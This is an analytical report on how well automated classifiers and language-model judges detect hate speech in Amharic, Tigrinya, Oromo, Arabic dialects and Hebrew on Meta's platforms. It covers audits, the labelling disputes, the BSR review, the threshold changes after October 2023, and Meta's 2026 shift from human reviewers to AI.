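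That October Dejene Assefa, an activist with more than 120,000 followers, called in Amharic for people to kill Tigrayans, whom he likened to thorns in a forest. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who is fluent in Amharic, reported the post, and Facebook at first told her it broke no rules. Facebook removed the post after nearly 24 hours, by which time users had shared it almost 900 times, and copies stayed up on other pages. The vocabulary of the war was also changing quickly. In July the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had called the rebels "weeds", and pro-government accounts began using the word for all Tigrayans. A classifier trained on posts from June would probably not have learned to treat the word for weeds as abuse.

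Meta replied that it had long been doing safety work in Ethiopia and was ready to do more. In December 2021, its Oversight Board asked for an independent assessment of how its moderation performed in conflicts. According to Crisis Group, Meta answered that its internal review was sufficient and that it could not publish the review for safety and privacy reasons.

### Fourteen advertisements

By 2022 Facebook was describing its efforts in Ethiopia as "industry-leading" and said it had technology to identify hate speech in Amharic automatically. That June Global Witness tested the claim with the method it had used in Myanmar. For *'Now is the time to kill'*, the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen collected 12 of the worst Amharic posts on Facebook, four each against the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. Some called for people to kill, starve or "cleanse" a group, and others compared people to animals.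 None relied on coded language. Global Witness submitted the texts as advertisements scheduled for a future date and deleted them once Facebook had decided whether to approve them.

Facebook approved all 12. A Meta spokesperson called the approvals a mistake and said the company had invested heavily in Ethiopia, including in staff with local expertise. A week later the group submitted two more examples, and Facebook approved both within hours.

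These were easy cases, and bad luck is unlikely to explain 14 misses out of 14. But the test can't show which part of the system failed. Each advertisement was an image of text on a plain background, so software had to extract the Amharic characters before a text classifier could score them. All 14 advertisements would have been missed if that extraction failed, if Facebook did not run its Amharic classifier on advertisements, or if the classifier ran and scored every sentence as harmless.

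Global Witness argues that Facebook must be even worse at detecting hate speech in posts than in advertisements, because Facebook says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard. This doesn't follow, since a stricter standard forbids more content but does not make a classifier better at recognising Amharic. Readers can also report posts. And Meta says it can review advertisements again once they are live, but these advertisements never went live.

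The group's notes contain better evidence about posts. People had reported all 12 of the original posts to Facebook, and five were still online when the group ran its test. The notes don't make clear whether Facebook or the people who posted them had removed the other seven. Leaving up at least five explicit examples after users reported them was a failure of review as much as of detection. If Facebook had removed the other seven, it later approved as ads sentences it had already judged to break its rules.

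### Characters missing from the vocabulary

Tigrinya has over 7 million speakers and uses the Ge'ez script, as does Amharic. The script has more than 200 characters, each usually standing for a consonant and a vowel together, and Tigrinya needs some that Amharic does not. Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023) reports Nicholas and Bhatia's finding that some multilingual models lack certain Tigrinya characters.

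A tokenizer can split a rare word into fragments only if its vocabulary contains the word's characters. If a character is missing and the tokenizer has no smaller units to use, it inserts an "unknown" symbol. Some tokenizers replace only the missing character with this symbol, but others, including the type that BERT models use, replace the whole word.

Suppose somebody writes a four-word threat in Tigrinya, and the verb contains ቐ, a character that Amharic does not use. If ቐ is missing from the vocabulary, a BERT-type classifier receives three words and an unknown symbol. It would receive the same input if the writer had chosen a friendly verb that also contains ቐ, so both sentences would get the same score and no threshold could separate them. More labelled examples wouldn't help, because the tokenizer would replace the verb with the unknown symbol in those too. The developer has to add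 the character to the vocabulary and then train the model on enough Tigrinya text to learn how people use it.

Many newer models avoid the unknown symbol by splitting a missing character into bytes, the units in which computers store text. This loses no information, but it can turn one Ge'ez character into three pieces that mean nothing on their own. The splitting probably contributes to the high token counts that Burkert and colleagues measured for Tigrinya.

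Nobody outside Meta knows whether its classifiers had this fault. The company has described multilingual systems, including one from 2021 that covers more than 100 languages, but Rest of World notes that social media companies rarely disclose how they use such models or how well they work. Lesan, a start-up in Berlin, has been addressing the shortage of Tigrinya text by scanning books and magazines with character-recognition software it built for the purpose.

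### Three public classifiers on 838 posts

Outsiders can audit public classifiers, though not Meta's. Chala collected 951 posts in Amharic and Oromo from public pages and accounts on Facebook, X and TikTok. The posts date from 2020 to 2025 and cover the Tigray war, the assassination of the singer Hachalu Hundessa, Covid-19 and the conflicts in the Amhara and Oromia regions. Two coders labelled each post as hate speech, neutral, or counterspeech (speech that challenges hate). Chala dropped the posts that did not fit a yes-or-no decision. Of the 838 that remained, 597 were hateful.

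The first classifier was Google's Perspective. It supports neither language and rejected every post, so Chala also gave it human translations into English, and it scored 687 of them. The second was AfroXLMR, a language model for African languages, which Chala fine-tuned on Amharic examples from a hate-speech dataset called AfriHate. The third, Amharic mBERT, handles only Amharic. The false positive rates below are calculated from Chala's counts.

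| Classifier | Language | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, on English translations | Amharic | 11% | 100% | 0.20 | 0% |
| Perspective, on English translations | Oromo | 9% | 100% | 0.16 | 0% |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 64% | 91% | 0.75 | 14% |
| AfroXLMR | Oromo | 17% | 94% | 0.29 | 3% |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 56% | 86% | 0.68 | 21% |

Perspective's recall of about 10% is a bad sign for translate-then-classify, since human translators should do better than a machine. However, Chala had masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which probably lowered recall because a classifier trained on toxic comments is likely to depend especially heavily on such words. Perspective also flagged none of the 185 harmless posts that it scored. A lower threshold might therefore have caught much more hate speech while flagging only a modest number of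 harmless posts, but we can't tell from precision and recall at one threshold.

Amharic mBERT had an F1 of 0.68 on new posts, compared with a reported 0.92 on data like its training set. A platform that relied on the published score would have expected much better performance than it got.

AfroXLMR's result in Oromo is a test of cross-lingual transfer. Recall fell from 64% in Amharic to 17% in Oromo, and Chala attributes the drop to a lack of training data, since the model was the same in both languages. But Amharic is a Semitic language in Ge'ez script, while Oromo is a Cushitic language in Latin script, so transfer between them should be hard. The article is also inconsistent about whether AfriHate contains Oromo examples. If it does, a model fine-tuned on them might do far better than 17%.

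Chala concludes that the classifiers' main error is missing hate speech, and that wrongful flags are comparatively rare. This is true on the test set, but 71% of its posts were hateful, which makes precision look high. AfroXLMR flagged 20 of the 139 harmless Amharic posts, or 14%. If its error rates were the same on a million posts, 1,000 of them hateful, it would flag about 640 hateful posts and 144,000 harmless ones. The real number of wrongful flags would surely be lower, because Chala chose posts about politics and conflict, and most posts are easier to recognise as harmless. Still, the audit is no evidence that a platform could safely let these classifiers delete posts automatically.

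The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate. Such counterspeech made up 17 of AfroXLMR's 20 false positives in Amharic and 20 of Amharic mBERT's 29. Some of the 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and counter-speakers Chala interviewed had run into the same problem on the platforms. They said they avoided certain words, or paraphrased a hateful post instead of quoting it, because they expected automated systems to penalize them for the vocabulary.

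### Language models as judges of Ethiopian posts

Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *AI models for detecting and generating hate speech*, tested language models as judges of hate speech in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya and found that the models detected it less effectively than in English. The researchers propose changes to Ethiopia's national AI policy, including stronger support for the country's languages.

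The same researchers' earlier paper, *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (2025), reports detailed numbers. They collected comments on TikTok and YouTube videos by Ethiopian public figures who are frequent targets of abuse. Expert annotators who knew the languages labelled the comments, and the test used 1,000 per language, half of them hateful. Each model received instructions in English and six labelled examples in the language being tested.

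Accuracy ranged from about 37% to 54% in the three Ethiopian languages, when guessing would give 50%, and from 66% to 91% in English. GPT-4o, the best-known model in the test, caught 86% of the hateful comments in English, 32% in Tigrinya, 21% in Amharic and 8% in Oromo. It caught only 15% of those in English mixed with words from Ethiopian languages.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the highest F1 in Amharic, 0.67. It caught all 500 hateful comments but also flagged about 486 of the 500 harmless ones. A program that flagged everything would have scored almost the same. GPT-4o flagged few Amharic comments, and only 51% of those were hateful, about what random flagging would achieve on a test where half the comments are hateful. Changing the threshold would probably not have helped either model.

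Some rows in the paper's results table duplicate one another, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any one model's score. The models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and most of the others were small. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the larger open models in a compressed form that made them much worse in the Ethiopian languages. The scores are a reason for caution about cheap AI judges of that generation, but current frontier models may do much better.

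### Seven experts and 340 posts

Every score so far depends on the labels being correct. Researchers usually get labels by asking a few native speakers. For example, Ayele, Yimam and colleagues (2023) had two people independently label 15,100 tweets for *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches*. Chala's two coders agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

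*The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, a study of posts about the Tigray war, found far less agreement. It comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Iyer (2025) describes the method in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*. The researchers searched X by keyword and collected 5.5 million posts about the war. Over four months, seven experts, including journalists, activists and a former content moderator, labelled a random selection using a codebook based on X's own rules. They reviewed 55 posts a week and spent no more than an hour on the task, to limit their distress. According to Addis Standard's *Ethiopia* (2025), the experts were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English, and they labelled 340 posts in all.

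They disagreed about 71% of the posts. After five meetings to discuss the disputed ones, they still disagreed about 40%.

Experts sometimes lacked the knowledge needed to interpret a post. One post said, in Amharic, "Clean the cockroaches". Readers had to know that the government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches to recognise it as a call for genocide. One annotator knew the language but had spent the war in Tigray, under a communications blackout, and did not make the connection. Another, who lived abroad and had spent the war reading social media and archiving hateful posts, recognised it at once. Journalists were likewise better at spotting misinformation, and activists at spotting slurs against particular communities.

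Other disputes were about what a word meant to different groups. In Tigrinya, "woyane" (ወያነ) means "revolutionary". Eritreans use it for the TPLF, and during the war the Ethiopian government and its allies used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. Data & Society explains that the distinction matters because platforms may protect an ethnic group from attacks that they allow against a political party. Facebook's Burmese reviewers had faced the same difficulty with a word that could mean either China or the Chinese.

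The codebook caused further disagreement. Annotators could not always decide whether a post was dehumanising, and some found that the codebook left out new words people were using to dehumanise others.

A developer could resolve the cockroach case with better-informed labellers, because it has a right answer that they can reach through discussion. But discussion alone can't settle whether an attack on "woyane" targets a party or a people when the author has left that unclear. Someone has to choose a rule, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels will apply that choice to every similar post.

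Commercial moderators usually settle disagreements by majority vote. The DAIR researchers compared the labels a vote would have produced with those the experts reached through discussion, and 51% were different. A classifier that reproduced the majority's labels perfectly would therefore be wrong about half the time when tested against the discussed labels, although the same seven people produced both. Voting is flawed in an ethnic conflict because, as moderators told the researchers, the larger ethnic group always wins, whether or not it is right. Discussion can also fail, since a persuasive person can talk the others into a mistake.

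The 71% is not directly comparable with Chala's near-perfect agreement. Seven people have more chances to disagree than two, and the DAIR codebook had several categories, so some disputes may have been about the type of harm. Chala also used a yes-or-no label and removed 113 posts that did not fit it. A platform can't drop ambiguous posts from its traffic, so a classifier's score on a cleaned test set is likely to overstate its performance. The most useful measure would be how well a classifier agrees with informed people on a random sample that includes the difficult posts, and neither study reports it.

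The 15 commercial moderators the researchers interviewed worked under worse conditions than the experts. They sometimes had to review languages or dialects they did not know, had little time for each decision, and could rarely challenge a label. Their mistakes can end up in a classifier's training data, as a Burmese reviewer's did.

### The case against Meta in Kenya

On 3 November 2021, men followed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry, to his home in Bahir Dar and shot him dead. Facebook posts had identified him as Tigrayan and alleged links to the TPLF. His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful content and that Meta failed to moderate it. According to Crisis Group, they want an apology,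 about $2.4 billion for victims, changes to the algorithm and equitable moderation across languages.

Meta denies that Kenyan courts have authority over it. The High Court has ruled that they do, because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed the case. It also found the questions serious enough to go before an expanded bench. The court has made no finding that Meta's algorithms or moderation contributed to the killing. According to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, the truce in Tigray had collapsed by the time the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026. The hearing was to consider Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners want to add.

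## Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms: too many removals and too few

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, critics mainly accused Facebook of leaving hate speech up. In Israel and the Palestinian territories, they accused its parent company, Meta, of removing too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. Evidence supported both complaints. Both problems arose partly because, in 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

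### The review of May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a wider conflict, with Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. The Oversight Board later asked Meta to commission an independent study of whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta chose BSR, which had also assessed the company's role in Myanmar, and published the review in September 2022.

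BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine, and examined individual removals and account restrictions. Nobody knew how many Arabic or Hebrew posts there broke the rules, so BSR could not calculate recall or a false positive rate. It also thought Meta's data was too weak to publish in detail, so it reported its main findings without numbers.

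BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and missed more of the Hebrew content that broke its rules. But both errors occurred in both languages. Meta also mistakenly removed Israelis' posts and restricted their accounts, and it left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas. Groups that track antisemitism collected undetected posts that clearly broke Meta's rules, though BSR couldn't verify their data. The evidence on missed violations is generally weaker, because Meta had no measure of them.

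The missing Hebrew classifier helps explain both halves of the finding. With no classifier to flag their posts, rightly or wrongly, Hebrew speakers were less protected from incitement but also less exposed to wrongful automatic removals. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence. On peak days cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta was short of reviewers in both languages.

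The per-user comparison doesn't prove that the Arabic classifier was less accurate. If Arabic speakers wrote more posts about armed groups, an equally accurate classifier would still have wrongly removed more posts per user. BSR acknowledges that it had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language.

Some of the removals had little to do with classifiers. Meta banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which partly reflects US terrorism law. Hamas governs Gaza, and the rule had no exception for praising it as a government, so a classifier that applied the rule perfectly would still have removed a post that praised Hamas for repairing a road. In another case, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's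 holiest sites.

BSR found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias, where policies and processes that looked neutral affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers differently. Meta said in a note to its response that publishing the response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings or methods.

### Why "Arabic" is not one language to a classifier

BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the classifiers learned from decisions by reviewers who didn't always understand it. Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to Arabic speakers from elsewhere. Hebrew is more standardised than Arabic and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers usually knew the context.

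More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak some form of Arabic. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, studied the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, which count as low-resource despite having over 100 million speakers. The same word can have different meanings in different countries. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. The training datasets also contain too few examples of Arabic mixed with French or typed in Latin letters. A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that many models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic did worse than models trained on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

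Human review had the same gap. Moderators at Meta and TikTok told Elswah that they were sent posts from any Arab country, regardless of which dialect they spoke, and one blamed most mistakes on not understanding the language. The vendors that supply labelled training data also assigned Arabic speakers to label dialects they did not know. Elswah's evidence comes from 14 interviews, focus groups and a survey of 111 people, so it explains how errors arise but doesn't measure how common they are.

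A single accuracy score for Arabic can hide such errors. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful posts, 900 in forms of Arabic that the classifier handles well and 100 in Palestinian Arabic. If it catches 85% of the first group and 45% of the second, its overall recall is 81%, and Meta could not detect the problem from that figure alone. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how well models detect sexism in several Arabic dialects, recommends reporting results by dialect for this reason. It also found that models with similar F1 scores can make opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model, could flag religious discussion of modesty that annotators did not consider sexist, while smaller models fine-tuned for the task could miss sexism phrased as praise or advice.

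### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. The table tracks four of them through Meta's first response (Meta, 2022) and its later updates (Meta, 2023, 2024, 2025).

| BSR's recommendation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build working Hebrew classifiers | Launched | Complete | – | – |
| Consider a classifier for specific Arabic dialects | Experiments begun | Complete, as dialect identification | – | – |
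| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Testing options | In development | In progress | Complete, launched November 2024 |
| Track hate speech by the group it attacks | Assessing | Assessing | Assessing | No further action |

In the second row, "complete" refers only to Meta's decision to add software that recognises which dialect a post is in. That is a different task from recognising whether a Palestinian post is hateful, and Meta didn't say that it had built a harm classifier for any dialect.

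Such a classifier might not have been better. *What Majority Labels Hide* compared Atlas-Chat, a language model adapted to Moroccan Arabic, with Fanar, a more general Arabic model built on the same base. Atlas-Chat did better on all three test sets, but its lead was largest on the Moroccan set under only two of four prompts, so adapting the model to the dialect gave no clear extra advantage in that dialect.

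Dialect routing addresses the problem BSR described more directly. Meta launched it more than two years after BSR's review, having concluded from two years of data that it would make moderation of the most severe Arabic content more precise. Routing can directly help only where a person makes the decision. It doesn't correct a classifier that removes posts automatically, though it could do so indirectly if Meta retrains the classifier on the better-informed labels. Meta wrote in 2025 that it expected fewer errors, but gave no error rates from before or after the launch.

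By June 2025, Meta counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as "complete", a label it also applies to partial implementation. It dropped the tracking of hate speech by target, citing limited resources and other priorities. Meta therefore still has no published measure of how common antisemitic or anti-Palestinian posts are, which it could use to show whether its classifiers miss more of one than the other.

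### From 80% to 25%

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that managers made the automatic filters stricter across the region, and then stricter still in the Palestinian territories alone.

Meta normally hid a comment only if its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% in part of the Middle East, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories. The office of US Senator Warren gave these figures in a letter to Meta, quoting the Journal. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) says the cut to 40% covered Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories.

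Meta separately confirmed to the Oversight Board that it had lowered the thresholds of several classifiers for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages (*Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, 2023). It had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. The Board's decision gives no percentages and concerns removals rather than hidden comments, so the 80, 40 and 25 percent figures depend on the Journal's reporting.

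To illustrate the effect of such a change, suppose that users post 100,000 comments in a week and 4,000 of them break the rules. Assume also that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of comments with scores around 30% break the rules.

| Score | Harmful comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 900 | 100 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,200 | 800 |
| 25% to 40% | 900 | 2,100 |
| Below 25% | 1,000 | 93,000 |

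Adding up the rows above each threshold gives the error rates.

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 22.5% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 52.5% | 0.9% | 70% |
| 25% | 6,000 | 75% | 3.1% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% raises the number of harmful comments hidden from 900 to 3,000 and the number of harmless comments hidden from 100 to 3,000. The last step is the least accurate, since 70% of the additional comments it hides are harmless.

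According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. In the example, 1,900 harmful comments stay visible at the 40% threshold. A region with half as many harmful comments and the same spread of scores would have 950 visible. To reach a similar number in the first region, Meta would have to lower the threshold to 25%, which would hide another 2,100 harmless comments. Readers in the two regions would then see about as much abuse, but people in the first would have far more of their legitimate comments hidden, so whether this is equal treatment depends on which of those two outcomes should be equal.

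The calculation also assumes that a score means the same thing in every dialect. If the classifier scored harmful Palestinian comments too low because it didn't recognise the words, a lower threshold would be a sensible correction. If it scored harmless comments too high, a comment with a score of 25% might have only a 10% chance of being a violation. BSR had warned a year earlier that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic, and Meta gave that dialect the lowest threshold. Without labelled comments in the dialect, nobody outside the company can tell how much harm the low threshold did.

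Lowering the threshold may have had very little effect in Hebrew. Shtaya reports that Meta admitted internally, soon after 7 October, that it wasn't using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Meta had told the Oversight Board that its changes covered all languages, but a lower threshold has no effect on comments that no classifier scores. The same rule could therefore have hidden many more comments in Arabic than in Hebrew.

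Some visible mistakes came from other systems. Instagram's translation feature turned a profile with the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God" into a sentence about "Palestinian terrorists", and Meta apologised. The Oversight Board's case concerned a video of a woman begging for her life as kidnappers took her hostage on 7 October. A user had posted it to show the horror of the attack, and Meta's system removed it because it matched a bank of prohibited videos. The match was correct, and the rules at the time required removal. Meta later made an exception for posts that condemned the kidnappings, and the Board found that it should have done so sooner.

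### Whether Hebrew detection improved

Meta reported launching its Hebrew classifier in September 2022, but warned that accuracy is harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages. Hebrew has about 10 million speakers. Meta added moderation resources for Hebrew after October 2023.

The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that experts re-examined decisions by moderators and automated systems in Arabic, English and several other languages, and Meta calculated an accuracy score. For some Hebrew decisions, the internal documents described this scoring as "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". The former employee blamed a shortage of Hebrew-speaking reviewers and said that checks in Hebrew were ad hoc. Meta replied that it had several systems for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including review by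 Hebrew speakers.

The Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh has tested Meta's advertising review with the method Global Witness used in Myanmar and Ethiopia. Abukhater (2025) reports in *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza* that Meta approved 19 advertisements containing violent incitement in Hebrew and Arabic in November 2023. In May 2025 the group submitted 40 advertisements in Hebrew, including calls to burn Gaza with all its inhabitants, and Meta approved all of them.

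As with Global Witness's tests, the fault may lie in advertising review rather than in the classifier for the language. The Intercept (2023), which worked with 7amleh on the first test, raised the same possibility. That test also included Arabic advertisements, which Meta approved despite having had an Arabic classifier for years.

7amleh's reports about ordinary posts are more relevant to the classifier. Between October 2023 and May 2025 it sent Meta 2,265 cases of harmful content, mainly in Hebrew, and Meta removed most of them. Meta's systems had evidently failed to act on many posts that the company was willing to remove once they were reported. The number doesn't measure recall, because 7amleh campaigns for Palestinian rights and looked for such posts. The cases also include no comparable count of Arabic incitement against Israelis. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a joint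 letter from civil society groups, called Meta's response to BSR insufficient on both Arabic over-removal and hostile speech in Hebrew.

### Arabic speakers judge Facebook's removals

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examined the opposite error, excessive removal. Annotators from six Arab countries reviewed Arabic posts that Facebook had removed. They generally agreed with the removal of clear hate speech, including posts attacking Jews and Israelis. They were much less likely to agree with the removal of posts that supported Palestine, Palestinian resistance or prominent Palestinians without hate speech.

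Facebook had probably removed many of these posts under other rules, such as its ban on praising listed organisations. The annotators' disagreement therefore doesn't show that a classifier misread the Arabic, and better training data would not resolve it. Meta narrowed the rule in 2024, replacing its ban on "praise" with one on "glorification" and allowing more discussion of listed groups in contexts such as elections and human rights. A classifier trained on earlier removals would have learned to flag some posts that Meta now permits, unless the company relabelled them.

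## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that new AI systems would take over much of its human reviewers' work. Sixteen months earlier, it had begun sending Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect.

### What Meta announced

Meta (2026) said it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the systems as built on large language models, which makes them AI judges.

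Meta's older automation already handled most removals, but people still made many of the decisions that depend on understanding language. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation accounted for 81% of all removals of ordinary posts and comments in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and 99% of spam removals. It accounted for 49% of removals for hateful conduct and only 11% for violence and incitement. For Burmese or Amharic, replacing human reviewers with language models matters most in these last two categories.

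According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), experts will still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the "most complex, high‑impact decisions". Meta's examples are reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. They don't include ordinary appeals against the removal of a post. The content rules stay the same, and users can still report posts and appeal.

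Meta also said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a model had consistently beaten the existing systems in all its tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. A year earlier, it had already seen language models outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station.

The early results Meta published in March cover scams, impersonation, hijacked accounts and sexual solicitation. For sexual solicitation, the models caught more than twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the results cover hate speech or incitement in any language.

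### Languages spoken by 98% of people online

Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with "around 80 languages" before. The announcement doesn't give the number of languages now covered or the share of people the earlier 80 reached, so outsiders can't work out how large the increase is.

Meta could reach 98% of people online and still leave out most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. About 6 billion people are online, so the remaining 2% is some 120 million people. Ethiopia's 6 or 7 million Facebook users make up only about 0.1% of people online, so Meta could leave all of them out and still reach 98%. Nothing suggests that it has, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell.

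Many people also speak more than one language. If the systems handle Amharic but not Oromo, someone who knows both and posts in Oromo still speaks a covered language.

The claim is easy to misread. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), restated it as 98% of the languages that people online speak, which would be a far larger achievement.

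A language model will classify text in almost any language, including those it handles badly, so covering more languages doesn't mean moderating them accurately. The old figure of "around 80" languages may have reflected a stricter standard. Meta's 2025 report to the EU describes a review team that works in over 80 languages, so the old figure is probably the number in which Meta had people who could read a post. If so, Meta is expanding into languages where it has no reviewers, and it can't compare a model with experienced reviewers there unless it first finds some.

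Meta also says the systems understand cultural nuance, regional code words and slang. Its example is a fake sporting goods shop, which a model detected from the real brand's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. This may be good fraud detection, but it isn't evidence that the model can recognize insults in Tigrinya.

### Half the review requests by June

The rollout went faster than "over the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed informants, that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests. heise's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, adds that Meta planned for AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the planned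 share for those types above 90%. The informants expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to better quality.

If models handle half of all requests, their share in a small language could still be much higher or lower. Around two-thirds of the reviewers in Meta's 2025 count for official EU languages worked in Spanish or Portuguese, partly because those teams also cover other continents. If requests are similarly concentrated, models could handle half of them without handling any in Latvian, or handle every Latvian request with almost no effect on their overall share.

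The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) reported in August that Meta had about 5,900 moderators for the EU, down from about 7,700 in March.

When Meta cuts reviewers, it also loses the labels they produce. The new models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, according to heise, and Meta wrote in its 2025 report that it also checks its automation against human judgments. In a language with three reviewers, those three people may do all the human review, supply the training data and provide the only way to test the models. Cutting them would save little money and make later errors much harder to detect.

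### 13% fewer mistakes, on average

Meta's main evidence is two averages. In a November 2026 statement to the Guardian, reproduced in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said its latest tests showed the systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and finding 10% more actual violations. It had given the Financial Times the same figures in June.

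If these gains hold up, they are useful because the models reduce both kinds of error at once, which lowering the threshold would not do.

Both figures are relative, and Meta gave no starting point. Finding 10% more violations could mean a rise in recall from 20% to 22% or from 80% to 88%. The statement also left out the size of the test, the mix of policy areas and how Meta established the right answer when a model and a reviewer disagreed. The gains for sexual solicitation were much larger than the averages. If the averages include that area, the gains elsewhere must be smaller on average, and in some areas the models may do worse than people.

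The most important omission is a breakdown by language. Suppose a test contains 100,000 decisions, 95% of them in large languages, and human reviewers get 10% wrong in every language.

| Invented example | Decisions | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 95,000 | 9,500 (10%) | 7,790 (8.2%) |
| Small languages | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 910 (18.2%) |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 (13% fewer) |

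Meta reports that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall. They could do so while making 82% more mistakes in the small languages. They might also beat human reviewers by far more than 13% where the reviewers don't know the dialect, as was the case with many of Meta's Arabic reviewers before 2024.

Meta is also changing how it measures what its systems miss. It estimates the prevalence of harmful content by labelling samples of what people see. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help with this measurement, starting with the next reports. The estimates depend on who does the labelling. On Instagram, measured nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows. If similar language models both enforce the rules and label the samples, a Burmese slur that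 neither recognises will stay online and be counted as harmless. Human Burmese speakers would have to label at least some of the sample to catch such errors.

### Staff accounts and the Oversight Board

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from unnamed Meta employees who said the change was going badly. According to Harrison Dupré's summary, they said the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Users then find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. "It's been really a mess," said one employee, describing attempts to contact teams that no longer existed.

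The employees also spoke of "skeleton teams", but summaries differ on how small these are. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes some groups as losing half or two-thirds of theirs.

These accounts contain no error rates and name no particular language. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs may also judge the replacement too harshly. Still, they know the system from the inside, and an insider had made a similar complaint about wrongly removed posts to the Financial Times five months earlier. Their claim is also consistent with Meta's averages, since most of the errors could be in languages that barely affect an average. Meta replied with those averages, denied political bias and said that users can appeal.

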